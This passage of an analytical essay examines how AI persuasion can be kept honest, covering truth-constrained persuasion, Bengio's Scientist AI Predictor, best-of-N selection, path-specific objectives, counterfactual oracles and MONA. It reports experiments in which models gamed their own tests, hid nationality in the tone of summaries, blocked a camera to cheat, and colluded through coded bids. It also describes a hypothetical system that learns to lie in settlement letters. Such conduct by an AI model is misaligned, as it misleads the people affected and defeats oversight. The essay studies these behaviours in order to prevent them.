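A developer might answer that they could forbid a model from making false statements and let it compete for attention, sales or votes using true ones, so the audience wouldn't have to catch the false ones.

There is good evidence that such a rule helps. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. When GPT-4o argued for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100, and 22.8 per cent of the model's main factual claims were false. In another experiment, they told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments while still trying to persuade. False claims fell to 5.9 per cent, or from about 2.9 to 0.7 per conversation, and belief rose by only 4.6 points. Arguments against the theories worked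 about as well as before, so the rule mostly weakened persuasion that depended on false claims.

The model still made people more confident in theories that were overwhelmingly false. This may be partly because it still made some false claims and partly because it selected true ones that supported only one side. Costello and colleagues did not train the model on its success at changing beliefs. El and Zou did train on success, with similar instructions, and most kinds of harm increased.

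A stricter rule would use a separate checker to discard any draft with a false claim before the audience's choices count. This should remove most false drafts, but competition will favour the ones it misses. Suppose 5 per cent of drafts contain a false claim, the checker catches 80 per cent of those, and a false draft always outsells a true one. About 1 per cent of the surviving drafts would then be false. If the system writes 20 drafts and uses the best-selling survivor, the chance that it is false is 18 per cent, rising to 87 per cent with 200 drafts. In practice, false claims have a smaller advantage, but a catch rate of 80 per cent is realistic. In a small comparison with human judgements, El and Zou's checker caught eight of ten misleading sales pitches and only six of ten messages that encouraged unsafe behaviour.

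Even a perfect checker for falsehood would pass text that misleads without a false statement. "High-quality materials" is a mild example, since it is hard to call false but may lead a customer to expect more than she gets. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. In its marketplace test, this training increased unverified claims by 55.6 per cent and paltering (misleading people with true statements) by 57.8 per cent. Evaluators were also more satisfied with the answers. A seller who trains a model on human ratings instead of sales may therefore still get some misleading text.

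Other harms have little to do with accuracy. A candidate who attacks "the radical progressive left" is expressing an opinion, and a post can encourage a dangerous stunt while describing it correctly. A truthfulness rule still allows a model to use either tactic if the audience responds to it.

The rule is still worth having because it seems to hinder honest persuaders very little. A seller could go further by finding out beforehand what customers want to know about a watch case, then scoring drafts only on whether they answer those questions correctly and fully. The system would then use a prediction about customers but get no reward for changing what they want. The seller would lose some of the advantage that AdLlama and the trained Llama gained from outcome scores. None of these studies measured how much of that advantage came from telling people something useful.

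The part of the system that aims at the audience can also be separate from the writer. In the selection experiment with Llama, a separate step aimed at the audience, using a reward model that only predicted how opinions would change.

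## A predictor with no stake in the contest, and the search built on top of it

A program whose only task is to forecast how people will respond gains nothing by changing their response. But another program can use its forecasts to choose a message meant to influence people, as one did with the reward model's forecasts in the British political experiments. A developer who wants the forecasts without the influence has to consider both the predictor and whatever uses its predictions.

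Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for a safe predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They describe the Scientist AI Predictor, a more exact version of the non-agentic system proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They set out requirements, argue that a system meeting them would be accurate and honest, and prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous system. They do not build or test the predictor.

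### Learning about people without imitating them

The Predictor estimates the probability that a statement, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", is true. Its target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a broad range of possible explanations of the world and giving more weight to those that fit the data better.

Most available data consists of things people have said, often for a purpose. A language model that learns to continue human text may pick up people's aims along with their knowledge. Bengio and colleagues would first convert the text into records of who claimed what, and when. If an opposing lawyer writes in a letter that her client will never settle, the record would show only that she wrote this. The Predictor must separately estimate whether the client will settle, and its possible explanations for the letter can include a bluff.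 It could therefore learn to predict when people bluff without learning to do so itself.

This conversion would have to work on enormous amounts of text. Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but provide no algorithm for it. They also assume that the Predictor will learn to treat "the client will settle" as a claim about the world rather than just something people write, and they recommend testing that assumption in any real system.

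### Training without regard to consequences

Under consequence-invariant training, the effects of releasing a model's outputs never influence how the model is rewarded or selected. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Its developers can penalise it for wrongly forecasting how a brief will affect an opponent, but they can't reward it for how its forecasts affect that opponent. If they later observe those effects, they may add them as ordinary records to a larger dataset for a new training run.

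The rule also covers the choice between finished versions. Suppose a law firm tries out five versions of the Predictor. If it keeps the one whose clients win most often, it is selecting for consequences. It also does so if it keeps the one whose forecasts are most accurate in the firm's live cases. A version that forecasts certain defeat for the other side may scare some opponents into giving up, which makes the forecast come true. Comparing all five on the same set of old cases avoids this.

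Bengio and colleagues use a simple game to show that accuracy alone does not prevent steering. A marker moves one step left or right each turn. If the published forecast of a step to the right is between 25 and 75 per cent, it becomes the actual chance of that step, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could steer the marker to position +10 without ever making an inaccurate forecast, by forecasting 75 per cent whenever the marker is to the left of +10 and 25 per cent whenever it is to the right.

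Their formal definition of consequence-invariance uses a symmetry to rule this out. Swapping left and right changes nothing that the Predictor knew beforehand, so the swap must not change its forecasts. The probability it gives a right step at +5 must equal the probability it gives a left step at −5, and at 0 it must give each step 50 per cent. A predictor steering towards +10 would break the symmetry, because it would give a right step 75 per cent at all three positions. The definition still allows some goals, such as steering towards 0, which preserves the symmetry.

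Plaintiffs and defendants are not in symmetric positions, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how much protection remains where useful symmetries are scarce. They require the training process to be symmetric, but not every Predictor it produces, since an imperfect predictor can make asymmetric errors. They also concede that the training process's symmetry would be difficult to verify from a system's behaviour alone.

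### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A published forecast can affect the event it predicts. Suppose a candidate's donors give only if the forecast puts her chance of winning at 50 per cent or more. With their money her chance is 60 per cent, and without it 30 per cent. A published forecast of either 60 or 30 per cent would then be correct.

Bengio and colleagues call a forecast q consistent if

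q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q)).

Here Q is the Predictor's answer, y is the event and x is what the Predictor knows about the situation. The last term supposes that the system releases q, and treats the release as an action that can change the future but not as evidence about the past. The Predictor can give an answer for any q. If the system releases 60 per cent, the candidate's chance is 60 per cent, and if it releases 30 per cent, her chance is 30 per cent. Neither answer reflects a preference for one result.

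Something still has to choose which number to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave this to the scaffold, the ordinary program code around the Predictor, and require it to follow explicit rules that people can audit. One rule they allow is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. But if the candidate's campaign controls the scaffold, the campaign could write a rule to publish whichever correct forecast makes her more likely to win. It would then be using an accurate forecast from an honest Predictor to influence donors.

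Sometimes no forecast is consistent. Suppose instead that the candidate's supporters relax when she seems to be ahead, so that her chance of winning is 30 per cent after a forecast of 50 or more and 60 per cent after a lower one. Every published forecast is then wrong, but the scaffold can release the one with the smallest error. In whole percentages that is 49, which is 11 points below the resulting chance of 60 per cent.

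### The safety bound

Training could still produce a harmful Predictor by accident. The scaffold therefore uses the Predictor as a guardrail, and withholds any answer whose release would raise the predicted odds of a specified harm by too much. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers would raise those odds beyond a set limit despite the guardrail. Such a Predictor would generally have to underestimate the harm repeatedly and in a coordinated way.

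To bound the chance of this, they group all possible Predictors by training loss, the measure of how far their answers are from the target. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let C be the most that training multiplies that share within a group. Then, at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines. The difficult part is showing that C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either directly in practice.

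Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many matching errors. In their example, the guardrail of a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share making all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence, but R could be much larger if the errors are correlated. A Predictor that misunderstood one general fact, such as how flattery affects lonely people, might make the same error in every conversation. If one Predictor in a million had that misconception, R could be about one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

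Their argument that C is small relies on consequence-invariance. Training contains no signal about the results of releasing answers, so it does not directly favour the dangerous Predictors in a group. It could still favour them by accident if they share some other feature that training selects for.

The argument does not cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, harm from honest mistakes, agents built on top of the Predictor, or several Predictors that interact. These exclusions matter in contests. If two opposing law firms each use a Predictor, a forecast for one firm's brief depends on how the other firm's system will choose its reply. The theorem also concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, so it offers little protection against a single oppressive brief. A firm might be able to file such a brief even if the Predictor makes no errors.

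### The best of 100 drafts

Suppose a firm has 100 drafts of a brief and defines the best as the one most likely to win. For each draft, it asks the Predictor for the client's chance of winning if the firm files it, then files the draft with the highest estimate. The Predictor has no preference among the drafts, but the selection rule has a world-directed objective because it scores each draft by the predicted outcome of filing it.

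In the litigation example, the broad brief was more likely than the narrow one to beat a small firm, but only because it overloaded that firm. A perfect Predictor would accurately report each brief's chance of winning, and the rule would select the broad one.

Bengio and colleagues point out that a system can be agentic even if its Predictor is not. The selection criteria they list as acceptable include accuracy on fixed data and lower predicted harm, but not a client's chance of winning. They do not claim that the list is complete, so the firm's rule may still be acceptable, but they have not analysed it.

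Suppose the drafts' true chances of winning have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and so do the Predictor's errors. If both follow a bell curve and are independent, the predicted chances have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen draft has a predicted chance about 18 points above average. Half of the variance in the predictions comes from errors, so only half of that advantage is real. If the average draft wins 50 per cent of the time, the firm will expect to win about 68 per cent of the time but actually win about 59.

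| Number of drafts | Predicted advantage of the chosen draft | Real advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 22.9 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 27.2 | 13.6 |

A Predictor that matched its Bayesian target would not overstate the advantage, because it would allow for its own uncertainty. In this example, it would halve each draft's predicted distance from the average. The best draft's predicted advantage would then be about 9 points, matching its actual advantage. The firm would avoid disappointment but still file the same draft, because the correction doesn't change how the drafts rank.

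Some of the real advantage can also come from influencing the opponent. Suppose the drafts' true chances vary for two independent reasons: the quality of the legal argument, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and how much the draft weakens the other side's reply, with a standard deviation of 3. Together these give the same standard deviation of 5 as before. On average, the best of 100 gains about 5.7 points from better argument and 3.2 from a weaker reply. The firm gets those 3.2 points even if nobody asked for a brief that weakens the reply or trained any part of the system to write one.

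### Is the search itself the hazard?

Some AI safety researchers regard searching for plans that work as the main danger, whether or not the system doing it is an agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of the Singularity Institute that Karnofsky criticised, have long defended this view. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) presents it through a thought experiment in which a plan is drawn at random from all possible plans that would achieve some superhumanly difficult goal, such as building a fast-running computer emulation of a whole human brain. According to MIRI, carrying out that plan would very probably kill everyone, because plans for hard goals are more likely to succeed if they gather resources and remove possible threats, and people are both a resource and a possible threat. Having a person decide whether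 to start the plan would not help, because the danger is in the plan itself.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue, includes a similar claim. One speaker says the problem lies in the difficulty of the search rather than in the AI that makes the decisions, so it would also arise with an oracle that only outputs plans.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan may turn the tool into an agent without this being explicit. This could be a side effect of something complicated, or the plan could get people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice. A commenter objects that a tool told to do one limited task and stop would not propose an agent, since an agent would not stop. The reply is that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains.

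More searching can also increase the risk. As with the false sales pitches, a firm that chooses from more drafts is more likely to file one with an improper tactic, even if the Predictor and the selection rule stay the same.

Still, choosing a brief differs greatly from MIRI's thought experiment. The model imitates ordinary briefs rather than drawing at random from every plan that would win, and a brief is only a few pages of text. The argument applies more strongly if the firm asks for complete litigation strategies, which could include endless document requests or hiring the only expert who might have testified for the other side. It applies most strongly to goals that no ordinary plan can reach, because the plans that work are then more likely to be strange.

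Bengio and colleagues prefer their design even when a system has to pursue a goal, partly because it puts the goal in explicit code that people can audit instead of leaving it hidden in what a model has learned. "File the draft with the highest predicted chance of winning" is a single line that anyone can read and change. The firm can look at fewer drafts or exclude certain kinds. If it had trained a writing model on wins instead, it might not know what the model had learned to aim at.

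An honest Predictor can also help people inspect the choice between briefs. The firm could ask it how likely the other side is to produce a strong reply to each one. The probability would be half as high for the broad brief as for the narrow one, which would reveal the overloading. A writing model trained on wins might answer that question less reliably.

This makes the explicit rule safer than a learned aim, but people can't tell which drafts the rule will choose just by reading it. They have to think of the right questions, and the firm auditing the rule may also profit from it. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls across the whole system.

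A guardrail has a similar limitation, because someone must first define the harm it is meant to block. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand optimisation would by itself arguably solve AI alignment. They do not need one for their theorem, which concerns a Predictor that nobody has trained to find gaps in the definition. But a search for winning drafts can exploit those gaps even if the Predictor does not. If the definition covers false statements but not excessive burdens, a burdensome draft can pass the guardrail and be selected.

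### What a human chooser changes

The firm could have a lawyer make the final choice. Karnofsky's original case for tools relied on this step. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and proposes either killing everyone or curing all diseases. A person can easily reject the first plan. A lawyer can likewise reject a draft that misstates the law, and she has a professional duty to do so.

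Winning drafts usually differ in less obvious ways. The lawyer can see from the text alone that the broad brief makes many arguments, but not that its advantage depends on the other firm having too little time to answer them. She may also want to win, and so treat a high predicted chance of winning as a reason to trust the draft rather than question it.

Her choice makes less difference than it seems to if the system has already made a shortlist. Suppose it shows her only the five highest-scoring drafts of the 100, and she picks one at random without seeing the scores. On average, her draft is about 7 points better than the average of all 100, compared with about 9 for the top-scoring draft. About 2.6 of those points come from weakening the reply, compared with 3.2 for the top-scoring draft. About four fifths of the search's influence remains because it had already removed the other 95 drafts.

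She would change more by choosing a draft from a random sample by the quality of its legal argument, and consulting the forecasts only afterwards. She could also ask the Predictor for the statements it relied on, which the design allows it to return with its answer. Bengio and colleagues accept that some of what a Predictor has learned may never appear in such statements. Even with a complete explanation, she would learn only that a draft wins by weakening the reply. The search would still favour such drafts unless the firm scored each one as if the reply did not depend on it.

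## Training rules that give no credit for changing opponents

To score a draft as if the other side's reply did not depend on it, a developer has to find the causal links that lead from the draft to the score and leave one of them out. A causal influence diagram shows these links as arrows. It has a node for the system's decision, one for the score and one for each other thing that matters, and an arrow runs from each node to whatever it directly affects. The simplest diagram of a contest is

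output → opponent's response → score.

### A test for control incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used such diagrams to work out which variables a system has reason to change. Let U be the system's score when it makes its best decision. Let U_(X_d) be its score if the variable X instead took the value that some other decision, d, would have given it, while the best decision kept all its other effects. The system has a control incentive on X if, for every decision that counts as best,

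E[U_(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

The diagram alone is enough to check whether such an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision allows a control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through X, to the score. That path runs through the opponent's response in the simplest diagram, and whenever the score depends on something the opponent does after encountering the output, such as settling a case or cutting a price. The test does not measure how strong the incentive is, and it can give the wrong answer if the diagram lacks an arrow.

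A system can benefit from knowing a fact about an opponent that it cannot change. A defendant's savings affect whether she settles, so a system that knows how much she has can choose a better demand. But its letter does not affect her savings, so the system has no control incentive on them. Similarly, the collector in the auction gained by predicting the rival's sealed bid but could not change it.

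The test does not distinguish honest from dishonest influence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that when people can override an AI, good conduct and manipulation both affect the AI's score through what those people observe. To treat the two differently, a developer has to draw separate paths for them and decide which should count.

### A settlement letter

Suppose a plaintiff's lawyer asks an AI for a letter offering to settle. If the defendant refuses, a trial will leave the client with $30,000 on average after costs. The defendant will accept any demand up to a limit. Before she reads the letter, that limit is equally likely to be $40,000, $60,000 or $80,000. She accepts a demand for $60,000 two times in three, so it brings the client an average of (2/3) × 60,000 + (1/3) × 30,000 = $50,000. Demanding $40,000 would bring $40,000, and demanding $80,000 would bring about $46,700 on average.

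The rest of the letter can raise her limit. Enclosing an engineer's genuine report raises it by $10,000. Falsely claiming that a new witness will testify raises it by $20,000, with or without the report.

| Letter | Best demand | Client's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Terms only | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| With the genuine report | $70,000 | $56,700 |
| With the false claim | $80,000 | $63,300 |

A system trained on what clients receive will learn to make the false claim. To prevent this, the developer could cut the arrow from the letter's text to the defendant's limit, but must keep the arrow from the demand to her acceptance. If the developer cut both, training would assign a demand for $500,000 the same two-in-three chance of acceptance as a demand for $60,000, and the system would learn to demand absurd sums.

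### Scoring against a default letter

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a general way to cut an arrow. The developer first identifies the "delicate" part of the world, which is hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate, such as people's political beliefs. An asset's market price is another example, because moving it deliberately may be illegal. Backtesting on recorded prices already cuts the arrow to the price.

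In the settlement case, the delicate part is the defendant's limit. The developer chooses a default output, such as a letter that states only the terms, and estimates what her limit would be after reading it. Training scores each candidate letter using that letter's demand and the limit estimated for the default. A demand for $60,000 therefore scores $50,000 whatever else the letter contains, and the false claim adds nothing to the score.

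The system can still respond to changes it did not cause. In an example from Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. Ordinary training teaches the robot to push the person into the river and take the short way. If training instead scores the robot as if the person had stayed on the path, it learns to go the long way, but it will still take the short way if the person falls in by accident. The system that writes settlement letters would likewise lower its demand if the defendant lost her insurance.

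The developer can estimate what would happen after the default by simulating it, by using a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or by assuming that part stays as it is now. For a single letter, a firm could send the default letter to some randomly chosen defendants and see what they accept. For effects that unfold over several rounds, the developer needs further assumptions or a simulator in addition to any experiments.

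A system can still change people after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method on simulated article recommenders, treating users' preferences as delicate. The method slowed the drift in those preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Similarly, a system that gains nothing from a false claim may still make one out of habit, so the lawyer has to check for false claims separately.

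The method also takes away the reward for honest persuasion. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund tested it in two small games in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023). In one, a program is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. It chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees only that choice decides whether to attack. The program earns 2 points if the opponent does not attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. Ordinary training taught it to defend every time, which is a bluff when it is weak. Removing the arrow from its choice to the opponent's decision taught it to retreat when weak. Against an opponent who attacks only when the program retreats, honesty lowers its average score from 2.9 points to 2.8.

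In the other game, the program sees a number and sends a signal to an opponent, who has to guess the number. The program can score only through the opponent's guess, so when training gave no credit for influencing that guess, the program couldn't learn anything, even how to send the true number. Sahbane and colleagues had more success with a "shield", which lets the program adopt a better strategy only after a check finds no deception in it. In both games, the shielded program learned the best honest strategy. However, the check went through every possible situation, which is practical only in very small games.

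The text of a settlement letter is like the second game, because its purpose is to change what the defendant thinks. If the system is scored against the terms-only default, it has no reason to enclose the engineer's report, so the client gives up the $6,700 that honest persuasion would gain as well as the further $6,600 from lying. The lawyer can recover the $6,700 by deciding to enclose the report herself and making that letter the default. The system would then demand $70,000, but it would still get no credit for finding a persuasive document that she had overlooked.

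### Forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) deals with a different path, in which an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, affects events through its answers. Publishing a forecast can make it come true, as happened with the candidate's donors, so an oracle trained to be right has an incentive to choose answers that will come true because they are published.

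Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, and at random, an automatic system hides the answer, waits for the event and scores the forecast. In all other cases, the reward is zero and people read the answer. If F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer, a suitable reward is

R = −I · (F − o)²,

where I is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 otherwise. The oracle does best by giving the average value that F would have if nobody saw the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does. Only the unread copy has an arrow to the score.

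Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones. For example, if a company would earn 6 without a published forecast, the network would forecast 6, and publishing that would raise the actual profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the training did not reward the network for giving it.

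This reward cannot apply to the settlement letter, because a letter that nobody reads can't settle a case. The oracle could instead forecast whether the defendant would accept each demand. To train it on this, the firm has to send some letters without seeing the forecasts. Suppose it does so in one case in 20, with a terms-only letter and a demand chosen at random from the three amounts. Clients in those cases receive about $45,600 on average, which is $4,400 less than with the best demand, so the average cost over all cases is about $220. In the other 19 cases, the lawyer reads the forecasts and demands $60,000.

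Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer, because the first oracle might then forecast what happens when people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the hiding happens only inside the model the system plans with, so nobody has to discard real answers.

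The method protects the lawyer, who reads the forecast, but not the defendant, who reads the letter. If the lawyer asks about letters with the false claim, an accurate oracle will forecast that they work better, and she may choose one for that reason. She can avoid this by asking only about letters she would be willing to send. The oracle could then accurately forecast how much the engineer's report would help, but she would have to think of enclosing it herself.

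### Approval before results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a rule for work that takes several steps. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The reward for each step is

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer gives it without seeing what the step leads to, and later rewards do not count towards earlier steps. Foresight therefore comes from the overseer's judgement, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning also gives a step credit for whatever follows it.

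Farquhar and colleagues applied the test from *Agent Incentives* and found that a system trained this way has a control incentive on its present situation, its immediate reward, and the overseer's approval, but not on later situations or rewards. It can still gain by misleading the overseer in a single step. If the approval is perfect, the system learns the best strategy. If the approval measures how well an imperfect expert would do from that point on, the system does at least as well as the expert.

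The MONA paper tested the rule in three settings where a system could get a high reward by cheating over several steps. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it used a list that was already sorted, so a program that returned its input unchanged passed every time. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, reliable tests.

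In the second setting, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while income and expenses predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. With ordinary training, the model scored higher because it learned to describe the same finances more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and then to base its decision on the tone. With MONA, it scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its score.

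The third was a grid in which a program had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. It could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original experiment's published data, that ordinary training led to cheating 91.5 per cent of the time. The program trained with MONA never cheated, and it did the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

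The approval in that experiment came from a strategy already known to be good. Heath replaced it with approval from a learned model, which is closer to what a developer would have. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so perhaps it never cheated because it had learned very little.

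For the settlement letter, the overseer could be a senior litigator who estimates how much money each draft will get the client. Training would use her estimate and never the defendant's answer. If she judges the report's effect correctly and rejects false claims, the system will learn to enclose the report and demand $70,000. Unlike scoring against a terms-only default, MONA can therefore reward honest persuasion.

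The training rule matters more when there are several letters. Suppose a system learns to send a series of polite requests for information, each reasonable by itself, until the defendant has spent so much on replies that she accepts a high demand. Training on the final payment rewards every letter in the series. With MONA, the reward for an early request depends only on the litigator's opinion of it when she reads it, so the system gains nothing from wearing the defendant down unless the litigator sees and approves of the plan.

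### When the overseer forecasts the opponent

An overseer who approves whatever looks likely to win has to forecast the defendant's response, so the system learns to write for that forecast even though the defendant is no longer in the diagram. If the litigator expects the false claim to raise the defendant's limit by $20,000 and doesn't object to lying, she will value the letter containing it at $63,300, the same value it would have in training on payments.

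Defenders of MONA can reply that the system still gets no reward for results the overseer did not foresee. Suppose a certain phrase frightens defendants into paying $20,000 more, for reasons no lawyer would guess. A system trained on payments would eventually learn to use the phrase, but one trained on the overseer's approval would get no credit for its effect. The overseer can still reward influence she anticipates, but she can refuse to reward kinds she considers improper.

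I find this reply convincing only while the overseer relies on her own judgement.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of giving approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer asks whether a step would help her carry out the task herself. Consulting a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, is riskier. In the loan setting, traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would then reward the signal without knowing it was there.

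Running the rest of the task to see what happens is riskier still. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the tone of the summaries again began to convey nationality. Approval based on simulated defendants would probably fail in the same way, because the system could learn what influences them. An accurate predictor, like the one Bengio and colleagues propose, would also weaken the reply, because better forecasts would leave the overseer with fewer unforeseen results.

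The litigator could avoid this by estimating each letter's value as if the defendant's limit were what it would be after a default letter. This combines MONA with a path-specific objective. Everitt and colleagues similarly suggest rewarding recommended posts by the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Honest persuasion again gets no credit unless a person builds it into the default.

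MONA has a drawback even without better forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it would probably not have produced AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a move that experts at first took for a blunder. Likewise, a brilliant, honest letter would earn no reward if the litigator failed to appreciate it. In early 2025, the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, because people could still detect most cheating and correct the reward.

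The firm can also undo the protection after training by keeping whichever of several systems collects the most money, which consequence-invariant training forbids.

### Tests with several strategic agents

A search for research papers from 2025 and 2026 found only one test of these methods with several strategic agents, described in an appendix to *MONA* by Farquhar and colleagues. The test was inconclusive. Two AI bidders competed in a series of auctions. Each had a limit on what an item was worth to it, and the winner earned the difference between its limit and the price. Each bidder had the higher limit in exactly half of the auctions.

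With MONA, the bidders learned from one auction at a time, and each learned to start low and bid up to its limit. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training over the whole series to produce collusion, in which the bidder who valued the item more would win each time for as little as a penny. Some bidders did experiment with colluding by telling each other their limits, and some used a code in which an opening bid of 0.0001 meant a high limit and 0.01 a low one. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the training set-up, which had to update several agents over long series. Since ordinary training never settled on collusion, the test could not show whether MONA prevents it.

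Sahbane and colleagues used two-player games in which the opponent's strategy was fixed. The calculations for the settlement letter also assume a fixed strategy. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) describes diagrams in which the opponent has their own decision and score, and can change strategy when the game changes. A training rule that opponents know about is one such change.

Defendants who often receive false claims about new witnesses will stop believing them, and the $20,000 effect will shrink. If defendants know that a firm's system gains nothing by bluffing, they may also take its genuine evidence more seriously. If the engineer's report raised their limits by $20,000 instead of $10,000, the honest letter would bring the client $63,300, as much as the false claim does now.
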